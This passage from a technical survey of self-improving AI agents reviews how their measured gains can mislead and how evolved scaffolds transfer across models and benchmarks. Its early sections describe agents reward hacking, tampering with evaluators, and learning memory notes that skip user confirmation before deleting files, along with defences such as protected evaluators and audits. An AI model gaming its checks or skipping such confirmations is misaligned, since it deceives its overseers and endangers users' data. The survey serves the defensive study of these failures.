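The effect on the writers is similarly hard to judge. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best Red Queen writer, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. But the individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the Red Queen writer ranged from 5% to 86%. The writer clearly got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but its papers may or may not have been better.

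The risk was clearer with mathematical proofs. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, and a human-designed prover averaged 4.07. One of the three graders had evolved in the same search as the Red Queen prover. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08, so the advantage disappeared. An evaluator that helped to shape an agent shouldn't also judge the final result.

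Programming is a safer use of the method, because the tests can stay in place and the evolving reviewer only adds to them. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen coding agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%).

### Safety drift

An agent can also become less safe without gaming its score. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. They found that agents could become less aligned with safety requirements as they accumulated memories, and that they sometimes introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools. These problems occurred even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

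An agent can game its score without editing the evaluator. For example, it might note that jobs finish sooner when it doesn't stop to ask for confirmation. If the benchmark measures only finished jobs, the note raises the score and the loop keeps it. Later, the agent reads the same note before a job that involves deleting a customer's files. The model's weights haven't changed, but an instruction in its memory now conflicts with its safety training.

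Zhang and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify such problems over many generations if its benchmark leaves out safety. They found no harmful behaviour in the DGM's agents, whose edits mostly concerned coding. A natural remedy is to add safety tests to the evaluation, although an agent could learn to game those too. Zhang and colleagues also suggest including a component that the agent can't modify and that can stop the rest of the system.

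### Defences and the evidence for them

The best-supported defence is to keep the evaluator where the agent can't edit it. The evidence includes a small experiment in which AEvo's unprotected runs produced reward hacking, and there is little reason to leave the scoring code exposed anyway. The DGM's missing markers show that the logs and other evidence the evaluator reads should be protected too.

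Hidden tests also help, but each score an agent receives reveals a little about them. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes this problem with AI agents that carried out alignment research. Anthropic removed the correct answers from the agents' sandbox and scored their predictions on a remote server, but unlimited submissions still made reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed the hacks only when it was very strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic ran the search on a dataset of chat preferences, which was harder to hack than its maths and coding tasks.

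AIDE² has a similar weakness, because after each rewrite the outer agent sees the grade computed from the private scores. Over 99 rewrites, it could gradually fit the inner agent to the private data. The gains on outside benchmarks are the best evidence that such fitting was not the main source of improvement.

Fixed reference labels can stop a changing evaluator from drifting on the cases they cover. The Red Queen reviewers were biased when judging AI-written papers, so a better reference set would also include human judgments of such papers. People would have to keep adding these judgments during the search, because the writers keep changing.

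Reviewing every change is now cheap enough to do routinely. In the tampering audit, Luna cost less than half a cent per test case when it had to find the suspicious lines itself. GPT 5.6 Sol cost about 14 cents and found 86.7% of the planted tampering, though it also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of testing a DGM agent. A sensible arrangement would have a model read every change and a person check what it flags before the version can become a parent. The model would still miss some tampering, and the person would have to go through many false alarms.

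Asking the agent to criticise its own work is less dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases. It had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench, and hacking increased in some setups.

The DGM's archive makes it possible to roll back a bad edit once someone has found it, but the earlier the edit was made, the more work may be lost. Undoing an edit from the eighth round of an 80-round run could mean discarding dozens of descendants, along with the testing that the researchers paid for. Removing only the faulty lines would save more of the work, but later edits may rely on them, and every score measured since the bad edit would need checking again.

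## Checking whether a measured gain is real

A gain can be false even when nothing has tampered with the score. The best version may have scored well by luck, the starting agent may have had a trivial fault, or the new agent may make more attempts at each task. Each error has its own check, and most take little compute compared with the search.

### The gain from a search that finds nothing

Suppose an improver proposes 99 changes, and none of them makes the agent any better or worse. The loop tests each version and keeps it if it beats the best score so far. Chen and colleagues work out what such a loop would report. They write each development score as

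r = u + e

where u is the true score, which is the same for every version, and e is a random error with standard deviation σ. The loop finishes with the highest of N + 1 scores, which belong to the N proposals and the starting agent. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, then

expected false gain = σ · m(N + 1)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws it is 2.51.

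Take an agent that truly solves 20% of tasks, and test every version on 60 of them. The standard error of a score is

σ = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60) ≈ 5.2 points

so the expected false gain is 2.51 × 5.2, or about 13 points. The agent really solves 12 tasks in 60, but the search would end with a score of about 20. It would also look like gradual progress. The i-th score has a 1-in-i chance of being the highest so far, so the loop would accept about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 changes along the way.

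Adding tasks reduces the false gain faster than cutting proposals does. Using 240 tasks halves it to 6.5 points, while cutting the proposals from 99 to 25 lowers it only to about 10.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but in most loops every version attempts the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be hard, all the scores fall together and no version gains an advantage. Suppose the agent always solves 6 of the 60 tasks, solves another 12 half the time, and never solves the other 42. Its true score is still 20%, but only 12 tasks vary from run to run, so the standard deviation falls to 2.9 points and the false gain to about 7. If no task varied, every version would get the same score and the loop would accept none of them.

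Shared tasks can also increase the false gain, because later proposals respond to earlier results on those tasks and may start to fit the tasks themselves. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a reference point, not a limit. A team can measure the false gain in its own loop by running the loop with shuffled feedback.

Rong He's simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) differs from the loop above, where all the progress would vanish on new tasks. In the simulation, individual edits really helped or hurt the agent, and only their average effect was zero, so selection could produce a better agent.

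Retesting the winning version takes fewer resources than any other check. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. Retesting on the same tasks reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but detecting whether a version overfits the search tasks requires held-out tasks.

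### Scores outside the search tasks

The DGM's Polyglot score rose by 24.0 points on the 50-task subset used in its search, but by only 16.5 points on all 225 tasks. The full set includes the subset, so the gain on the other 175 tasks was probably even smaller, at about 14 points if the initial and improved agents repeated their subset scores in the full test. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but it was considerably smaller than the subset score suggested.

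Testing the starting agent on the new tasks too is important because those tasks may be harder. In *Hyperagents*, the best agents from DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the subset, as did the DGM's best agent. But DGM-H's starting agent also scored 5.6 points lower, so the gain shrank only from 20.0 points to 18.3. Most of the drop came from harder tasks, though someone who saw only the final scores could have attributed it to selection.

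Scores do not always drop when an agent is tested on more tasks. Liu and colleagues froze the best agent from the Mendel Gödel Machine and ran it on all of Polyglot, where it solved 210 of the 225 tasks (93.3%), compared with 93.2% on the 60 tasks used in the search. The search had tried only 24 new versions from a starting score of about 51%. The formula gives a false gain of about 13 points for such a search, so luck could not explain most of the 42-point rise.

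The label "held-out" also needs checking. In Self-Harness, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used the tasks they called held-out to decide which edits to keep, so gains on those tasks are weak evidence of real improvement. They do report that in four of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the relative gain was larger on these tasks than on the practice tasks, which is some evidence against overfitting to the practice tasks.

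New tasks also don't help much if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the one in the loop. Chen and colleagues show that, on average,

measured gain − true gain = λ · (b_final − b_start)

where b is the loop's bias in favour of an agent's output and λ is how strongly the final grader shares that bias. Suppose the loop's judge likes long answers, and the search makes answers longer until this preference adds 10 points. A final grader with half the same preference would overstate the gain by 5 points. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of exactly correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so switching to another company's model may not be enough.

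### Weak starting points

The starting agent in *Hyperagents* scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. The paper calls this an interface failure and says that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. The gain from zero to DGM-H's final median of 71.0% therefore overstates the improvement in judgment. An agent could gain about 50 points just by giving every paper the same verdict in the right format, as one of DGM-H's reviewers nearly did.

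The reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, an earlier automated research system, is a more useful baseline because it already works. It scored 63.0% on the same test. DGM-H's median was 8 points higher, but its confidence interval includes 63.0%, so the lead is uncertain.

The mathematics grader shows the same effect. Transferred improvers raised its score by about 63 points when it started at zero, again because of its output format, but by only 3 points when it started with a strong human-written prompt.

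Weak starting points are still useful for comparing search methods. Every method in the paper-review experiment began with the same faulty agent, and several never fixed the fault. But someone deciding whether to run a search on a working product should expect a gain closer to the 3 points than to the 63. A fair test would first repair the output format and remove any time limit that handicaps the starting agent, as SICA's five-minute limit probably did.

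### Equal budgets

An evolved agent may do better because the search made more attempts, and spending the same computation on repeated attempts might work just as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They compared four ways of using five attempts per task:

- Independent attempts use the original scaffold each time.
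- Successive attempts use the original scaffold too, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt.
- Shared evolution revises one scaffold for all the tasks after each round.
- Task-specific evolution revises the scaffold separately for each task.

The original scaffold gave the model only a command line. For shared evolution, the researchers used an existing system, Agentic Harness Engineering, but switched off the part that looks for scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. The table averages results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each.

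| Method | No test results, final answer correct | Test results available, at least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Successive attempts | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Shared evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Task-specific evolution | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Simple repetition did best in both settings. Without test results, each model chose which of its independent attempts was best, and this beat shared evolution for all three models. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% with shared evolution, perhaps because it was revising the scaffold based on its own mistaken judgments.

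The right-hand column overstates how well any method that makes several attempts would work in practice, because a user with a new task usually has no hidden tests to pick out the correct attempt. But it does show that the extra attempts produced most of the apparent gain from evolution. On single attempts, shared evolution averaged 69.7%, only 2.1 points above the original scaffold.

A good objection to this comparison is that repeated attempts use extra compute on every future task, while a better scaffold can be reused without repeating the search. If the scaffold works on new tasks, the search could save compute in the long run, even if it did worse than repeated attempts at an equal budget.

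Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran shared evolution on 45 tasks, chose a scaffold using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. This is decent evidence against a large gain, but a test on 34 tasks could easily miss a gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also too few to choose a scaffold reliably, since a score on them has a standard error of about 15 points. The search had only five rounds, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from longer searches.

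### Tasks where changing the scaffold helped

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a scaffold to improve. A command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models themselves. The researchers therefore tried long games, which give an agent detailed feedback and require it to adapt to unfamiliar rules, and this time they started from well-developed scaffolds.

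ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score measures how many levels an agent completes and how efficiently it does so compared with people. Each method had 2,000 actions per game. The starting scaffold was VISTA, a strong design for these games, with its memory updates switched off.

| Average over 25 games | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
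| Fixed scaffold, successive attempts | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can update its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also change skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With the full set of changes, scores were about 80% higher than with the fixed scaffold. Opus scored higher on 19 games, lower on 4 and the same on 2. The agents wrote tools for jobs such as comparing two frames of a game or marking a route. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100.

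The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, where the agents had 12 hours for each of five games and simulators. They started with Claude Code or Codex, and the scaffold was reviewed after every three submissions or two hours. Opus 4.8's average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, an average relative gain of 11%. Scores improved in seven of the ten model-task pairs, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

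These results support changing the scaffold during a long, unfamiliar task. They don't show that a search can produce a scaffold that works better on other tasks, because the agents adapted their scaffolds separately to each game. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on the models having room to improve. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.

When repeated attempts serve as the baseline, each must also be long enough for the agent to succeed, because almost any longer search will beat attempts that end too early. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code in a library. On RoboLab, its hardest set of simulated tasks, it compared one two-hour session with the best of three 40-minute sessions. GPT-5.6-sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes and scored 1.6 points higher with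 the three short sessions. Three other models needed about an hour or more to succeed and scored 5 to 24 points lower when their time was split.

### The improver or the task agent

Even a fair comparison of whole systems doesn't show which part produced the gain. The improver may have written good changes, or the task agent may have been unusually good at using them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by varying one model while holding the other fixed. The improver could edit skills, which are written procedures the agent loads when needed, and on one benchmark it could also edit prompts and memories. The researchers scored each task before the improver saw its results, so later lessons couldn't inflate the score.

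The choice of improver changed results by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The small Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points to Claude Opus 4.6's 2.3. On one SkillsBench task, both models wrote essentially the same procedure, and the task agent succeeded with either version.

The task agent made a much larger difference. The table gives each model's starting score and, in brackets, its gain in points. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external software tools, and SkillsBench tests practical jobs in many fields.

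| Task agent's model | MCP-Atlas | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 (+1.0) | 3.6 (+4.4) | 0.0 (+5.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 (+4.3) | 20.7 (+19.3) | 4.7 (+1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0 (+7.0) | 26.2 (+15.8) | 0.0 (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 (+3.6) | 66.0 (+2.4) | 5.8 (+15.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0 (+3.2) | 73.2 (+2.8) | 24.4 (+3.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.0 (+3.6) | 74.2 (+2.6) | 25.6 (+5.8) |

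On the first two benchmarks, mid-strength models gained the most. Strong models had less left to gain, while the weakest often failed to use what the improver wrote. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When it loaded one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

Wang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with robots. A saved library added an average of 12.0 points when an agent's success rate without it was between 30% and 80%, 3.0 points when that rate was lower, and 0.9 points when it was higher.

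Lin and colleagues recommend spending money on a better task agent instead of a better improver. This is reasonable for written skills, but their experiment doesn't cover improvers that rewrite an agent's code, which is harder. A gap of 3.1 points is also large when most of the gains are a few points. Each gain in the table is the best of three, one for each improver, so selection makes it slightly too high.

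### A stricter rule for accepting changes

The checks so far apply after a search is over. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, REUSE, that limits false gains during the search. It addresses three causes of error: picking the best of several candidates, testing over many rounds, and writing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks. Standard corrections account for the number of tests but assume nobody has adapted the candidates to the test tasks.

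REUSE limits the improver's feedback from the test tasks to which candidate, if any, won each round. The improver gets no scores or logs from these tasks, but it can use any amount of information from a separate practice set. The test tasks can therefore influence the search only through a short list of decisions, and the rule accounts for every list that could have occurred.

To compare a candidate with the current agent, REUSE counts the tasks that only the candidate solves, n₊, and the tasks that only the current agent solves, n₋. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning at least this many is at most

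P(Binomial(n₊ + n₋, ½) ≥ n₊)

The candidate passes if this probability is below a threshold, which is a fixed fraction of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (a + 1)(a + 2) · C(t − 1, a) · K^(a+1)]

Here α is the acceptable risk of at least one false acceptance in the whole search, t is the round number, a is the number of changes already accepted, and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, a) is the number of ways those acceptances could be distributed among the earlier rounds.

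If α is 5%, each round has one candidate and the threshold is half of δ, then the first-round threshold is 0.00625. If the two agents differ on 12 tasks, the candidate has to win 11 of them. By round 50, after three acceptances, a candidate would have to win 36 tasks and lose none. On a typical 60-task test, REUSE would almost never accept anything that late.

The smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect is about

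Δ_min = √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of test tasks and d is the share on which the two agents differ. With d at 20%, the smallest detectable gain in the first round is about 18 points for 60 tasks, 6 points for 500 and 1.4 points for 10,000. A typical DGM edit changed the result on about 13 of 58 tasks and gained 1.1 points on average. Detecting a gain of that size would take about 19,000 tasks.

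Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land, a problem with plenty of data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. These results come from 30 runs with 2,000 test examples. An accepted change counts as a false acceptance if it brought no improvement on 50,000 other examples.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final true gain |
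|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Similar to SICA | 12.3 | 72 | 6.36 points |
| Similar to the DGM | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 points |
| Keep a group of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Standard correction for many tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE made no false acceptances, while 20.7% of the changes were false acceptances under the rule that kept a group of top scorers. Always taking the best of eight produced 75 false acceptances but reached the same final gain as REUSE, so the errors did little lasting harm here. The main benefit of REUSE was that every change it accepted could be trusted.

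REUSE's large lead over the standard correction is harder to explain. Its threshold is stricter than the standard correction's after the first few rounds, so the lead probably comes from something else, such as how candidates reached the test.

For coding agents, the rule is mostly impractical because realistic tasks are too scarce and expensive. It is still practical to follow part of it by letting the improver read full logs from one set of tasks but get only a yes or no from a second set.

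### Repeating the whole search

Testing a finished agent again measures its performance more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another search would find an agent as good. Only rerunning the whole search can show that, and the results can vary a lot. Weco's AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in one run and two in another. Cost is the main obstacle to reruns, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM run only on Polyglot, the cheaper of their two benchmarks.

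Each rerun should start from scratch, with any memory the agent has built up cleared. Wang, Li and colleagues did this three times for most of their conditions. Two successful runs don't establish that a method is reliable, since a search that works half the time will succeed in both runs a quarter of the time.

### How often studies make these checks

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, posted up to 17 October 2026, that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. The figures below cover tests of the finished agent and reruns of the search, but claims that a system has become better at making improvements need a different kind of test.

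| Check | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks | 90% |
| Tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| Comparison at a matched budget | 37% |
| At least two reruns, tested outside the loop's own choices | 22% |

The 60% may be too high. A language model did most of the first round of coding, and a human coder independently repeated it for a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174 and with the AI-assisted coding in 3. One more study later proved ineligible.

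In the corrected sample, 22 studies describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 45% of these used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% reported at least two reruns with independent tests. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 45% figure is wide, at roughly 27% to 65%. The AI-assisted coding seems to err in the studies' favor, since it credited them with properly separated tests more often outside the sample, where most codes were not checked individually.

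The sample also depends on how one reader interpreted the rules, and the literature search found only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. When a paper doesn't report a check, the gain may still be real, and the researchers may have made the check without reporting it, but readers often can't tell. Only 6 of the 90 studies combined matched budgets and reruns with independent tests during the search for improvements.

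### A short checklist

- Count every version that the search scored, and calculate the gain that luck alone could produce.
- Test the starting and final agents on tasks that influenced no choice, with a grader that played no part in the search.
- Repair trivial faults in the starting agent, such as the wrong output format, before measuring its score.
- Give the starting agent the same number of attempts and the same feedback, with enough time for each attempt to succeed.
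- Change the improver and the task agent separately before crediting either one.
- Rerun the whole search from scratch at least three times, and report every result.
- Include failed versions, test runs and human repairs in the cost.

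## Checking whether a new design works with other models and tasks

Held-out tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the search tasks, and the same model solves both, so a scaffold can score well on the held-out tasks and still be little use with other models or benchmarks. Suppose a search adds a reminder to keep replies short, because the model tends to ramble, and a rule to look for bugs in a folder called "src", because most of the benchmark's projects have one. Both changes raise the held-out score, but they won't help a model that already writes short replies and is working on a project with different folder names.

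Whether a search was worth its cost also depends on how well the resulting design transfers. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. *HarnessOpt-Bench* lists five releases in eight months for each of two model families. If a scaffold's gains disappeared with every release, its owner would have to pay for a new search about every two months.

Researchers can replace the model while keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. A different benchmark may test the same skill, such as fixing code, but with a different format, tools and scoring. Switching from Python exercises to the same kind of exercise in C++ is a smaller change, while switching from programming to web research is a larger one. Success after one kind of change is only weak evidence about the others, and many experiments make two changes at once.

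### The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with new models and on the benchmark that each search had not used. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (as in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
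| SWE-bench agent, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| Polyglot agent on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 | 16.5 |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 | 4.5 |

The gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is too large to be luck, so the evolved scaffold was clearly not tied to one model. Oddly, though, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved two fewer of the 200 tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold, but 19 more in the evolved one. The starting scaffold was probably the bottleneck, since it made both models overwrite whole files and gave them one attempt. The 40.5-point gain therefore partly reflects how badly that scaffold suited the newer model. Zhang and colleagues compared their agent with OpenHands using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear whether someone upgrading to 3.7 should have kept the evolved scaffold or switched to a good hand-made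 one.

Gains transferred unevenly between the benchmarks. On Polyglot, the agent developed on SWE-bench made 89% of the gain that the Polyglot agent made. On SWE-bench, the Polyglot agent made 15% of the SWE-bench agent's gain. One explanation is that SWE-bench demands more of an agent. Its tasks involve large repositories, so a search on it favors tools for viewing part of a file or shortening a long conversation, and those tools do no harm on small exercises. But the Polyglot agent had also developed string replacement, which should have helped on SWE-bench too.

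There are two other reasons for caution. Judging by the starting scores, o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the SWE-bench tasks, so each agent was tested with a new model as well as on a new benchmark. The 4.5-point difference is also nine tasks out of 200, about one standard error.

Results from *Evo²* (2026), which trains the improver's weights as well as changing the scaffold, suggest the asymmetry isn't a general rule. The scaffold it developed on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, solved 43.0% of held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. The scaffold it developed on SWE-bench Verified solved 48.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold solved 41.0%.

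Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on only the Python exercises in Polyglot. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search and somewhat worse on other languages. It still clearly beat the starting agent on those languages, even though its search had not included them. This is the easiest of the transfers because the exercises look much the same in every language.

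### Transfers to similar benchmarks

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's longest search used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests, and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task set from the same family, and reported separately on the 207 tasks that are not also in Verified. The score on those tasks rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one on Verified.

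They also compared the evolved agent with SWE-agent, a leading hand-made scaffold, using the same model, which the DGM's tests didn't do. SWE-agent solved 39.6% of the same 207 tasks, one task fewer than the evolved agent, so the search matched good human work but didn't clearly beat it. With GPT-5 the evolved agent solved 48.8%, against 48.3% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, but the models differ, so this doesn't show which scaffold is better. The same problem affects the comparison between the agent's 27.0% on the newer SWE-bench-Live Lite and the previous best leaderboard score of 24.7%.

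Hu, Lu and Clune's ADAS showed larger gains when its agents were transferred to other mathematics benchmarks. Agents it found by searching on MGSM beat the best hand-designed agent by 25.9 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on GSM-Hard. However, the three benchmarks are closely related. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, and GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers.

Optimised prompts can also help a model they weren't written for. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, and its score rose by about 9 points on average. Prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 mini itself raised the score by 12.2 points. The tasks stayed the same, and much of what GEPA puts in a prompt is advice about the task, which any model can use.

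### Changing only the model

*HarnessOpt-Bench* has the most systematic test of whether scaffolds work with a new model. It froze the final scaffolds from 180 searches and ran each with two models that the search had never used. It then measured what share of the gap between the starting score and 100% each scaffold closed. The averages below are for scaffolds by Claude Opus 5, the best of the five improvers.

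| Task | Model used in the search | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about company documents | 63% | 13% (GPT-5.4 mini), 45% (Grok Build 0.1) |
| Research in a fixed set of documents | 50% | 20% (GPT-5.4 mini), 16% (Grok Build 0.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22% | 2% (GPT-5.4 mini), 5% (GPT-OSS-120B) |

On these three tasks, every scaffold lost at least part of its gain with the new models, and Claude Sonnet 5's scaffolds for document research lowered Grok Build's score on average. Results were better on a fourth task, but its starting scaffold didn't work at all, so any working program counted as a gain.

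Some transfers failed because of problems that a user would fix in minutes. In 24 of 356 tests, the new model's service rejected the scaffold's requests, for example because they contained a setting that the service didn't accept, so the test scored zero.

*StarHarness* (2026) reports much better results on three benchmarks of business software and IT work. A scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 and then frozen raised the scores of all three other models on each benchmark, by 10.7 to 46.3 points. On ITBench, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 33.1% to 79.4%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78.7% in the same scaffold. But these scores cover the full benchmarks, so they may include tasks used to develop the scaffold.

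*TTHE* (2026) selected a scaffold using a DeepSeek model on a batch of database questions, then tested it with other models on the same batch. Scores rose from 32% to 56% with MiMo V2.5 and from 36% to 68% with GPT-5.5. The changes therefore helped more than one model, but they might not help on the next batch of questions.

### When a scaffold makes other tasks worse

A scaffold that helps on one benchmark can hurt on another, which researchers call negative transfer. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, starting from mini-swe-agent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The score rose by 2.0 points on those tasks but fell by 4.1 points, to 69.0%, on DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks come from entirely different repositories.

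Simple arithmetic makes this more likely for strong agents. If p₀ is the starting success rate, r the share of failures that a change fixes and q the share of successes that it breaks, then

gain = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

A change that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one, because the strong agent has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. If a change fixes half of all failures, an agent that starts at 20% could lose every task it used to solve and still gain 20 points. An agent that starts at 73% improves only if the change breaks fewer than about 18% of its successes, and at 90% the limit is under 6%. Meta-Harness fixed about 47% of the failures on DeepSWE and broke about 23% of the successes. Some of these fixed and broken tasks reflect ordinary variation, since two runs of an unchanged scaffold also give different results on some tasks.

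TransHarness tries to avoid changes that hurt performance on other tasks. It compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, then writes advice with a trigger that determines when the agent sees it. It tests the trigger on runs of other tasks and rejects advice that would appear in almost all of them. A separate review rejects advice that depends on the original task's solution. In one case, a draft told the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewer noticed that a successful run had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so the final version tells the agent to fix only failures caused by its own change.

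With the same model and starting scaffold, TransHarness raised the DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 76.4%. When Xia and colleagues replaced its advice to re-examine the evidence with a prescribed correction, the score fell to 65.5%. Apparently, it is risky to turn a fix that was right for one repository into a general instruction. Scaffolds built from 25 or 50 source tasks did worse than the original, while those built from 75 or 100 did better.

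The method improved scores for all 12 combinations of three models, two kinds of scaffold and two target benchmarks. The consistency is encouraging, but most of the gains were small, and the 95% intervals for the gains in the two highest-scoring combinations include zero. Xia and colleagues ran a separate search for each model and scaffold, so they tested transfer to new benchmarks but not to new models.

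*Harmony Harness* (2026) found the same weakness in Meta-Harness on two secure programming benchmarks. Scaffolds that Meta-Harness produced on one benchmark scored lower on the other than the starting scaffold did, with 39.3% against 42.9% in one direction and 36.7% against 46.7% in the other. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had about 28 and 30 tasks, so the losses may be only one and three tasks. Harmony Harness stores general changes separately from benchmark-specific ones and loads only the general ones on other benchmarks. It gained 14.2 and 23.3 points in the same tests. One of its scaffolds also improved security on a third benchmark by about 14 points in C and C++, which the search had not covered.

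### Benchmarks for transfer

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of benchmarks for self-improving systems and labels each by whether it works within a task, across tasks or across generations. None of the labels covers a change of model, and a benchmark with "transfer" in its description may not involve moving a finished scaffold to a new model or task.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve one general scaffold that DeepSeek V4 Flash used for search, office work and other agent tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result, raising the score on held-out tasks from 29.7 to 46.3. A set of three hand-made scaffolds, one for each field, scored 47.5.

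The held-out tasks came from the same five benchmarks as the practice tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold sorts tasks by type and has separate procedures for each of the two office benchmarks. This is a sensible way to raise the score, but a third kind of office task might suit neither procedure.

Huang and colleagues describe the scaffolds as transferable between models, but they repeated the search for each new model in their test, so the results show that the search works with several models. Even a repeated search could lower the score in one field. When Qwen3.7-Max ran the search and GLM-5.2 did the tasks, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

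*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reuse procedures, such as a way to check a search result. The procedures come from runs by three models, and each of the 267 test tasks shares at least one procedure with a training task. If an agent fails to improve, a lack of relevant training tasks can't be the cause.

The curated procedures helped models from two other families, Qwen and Gemma. None of the three automatic methods, including GEPA, improved performance in every setting, and some of their additions made the agents worse. The comparison gives the curated procedures an advantage, because experts helped to merge them and curators chose which ones to supply for each task. Still, the results suggest that useful lessons can transfer between models, and that current methods have trouble extracting them or delivering them to the right task.

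### When the tools change

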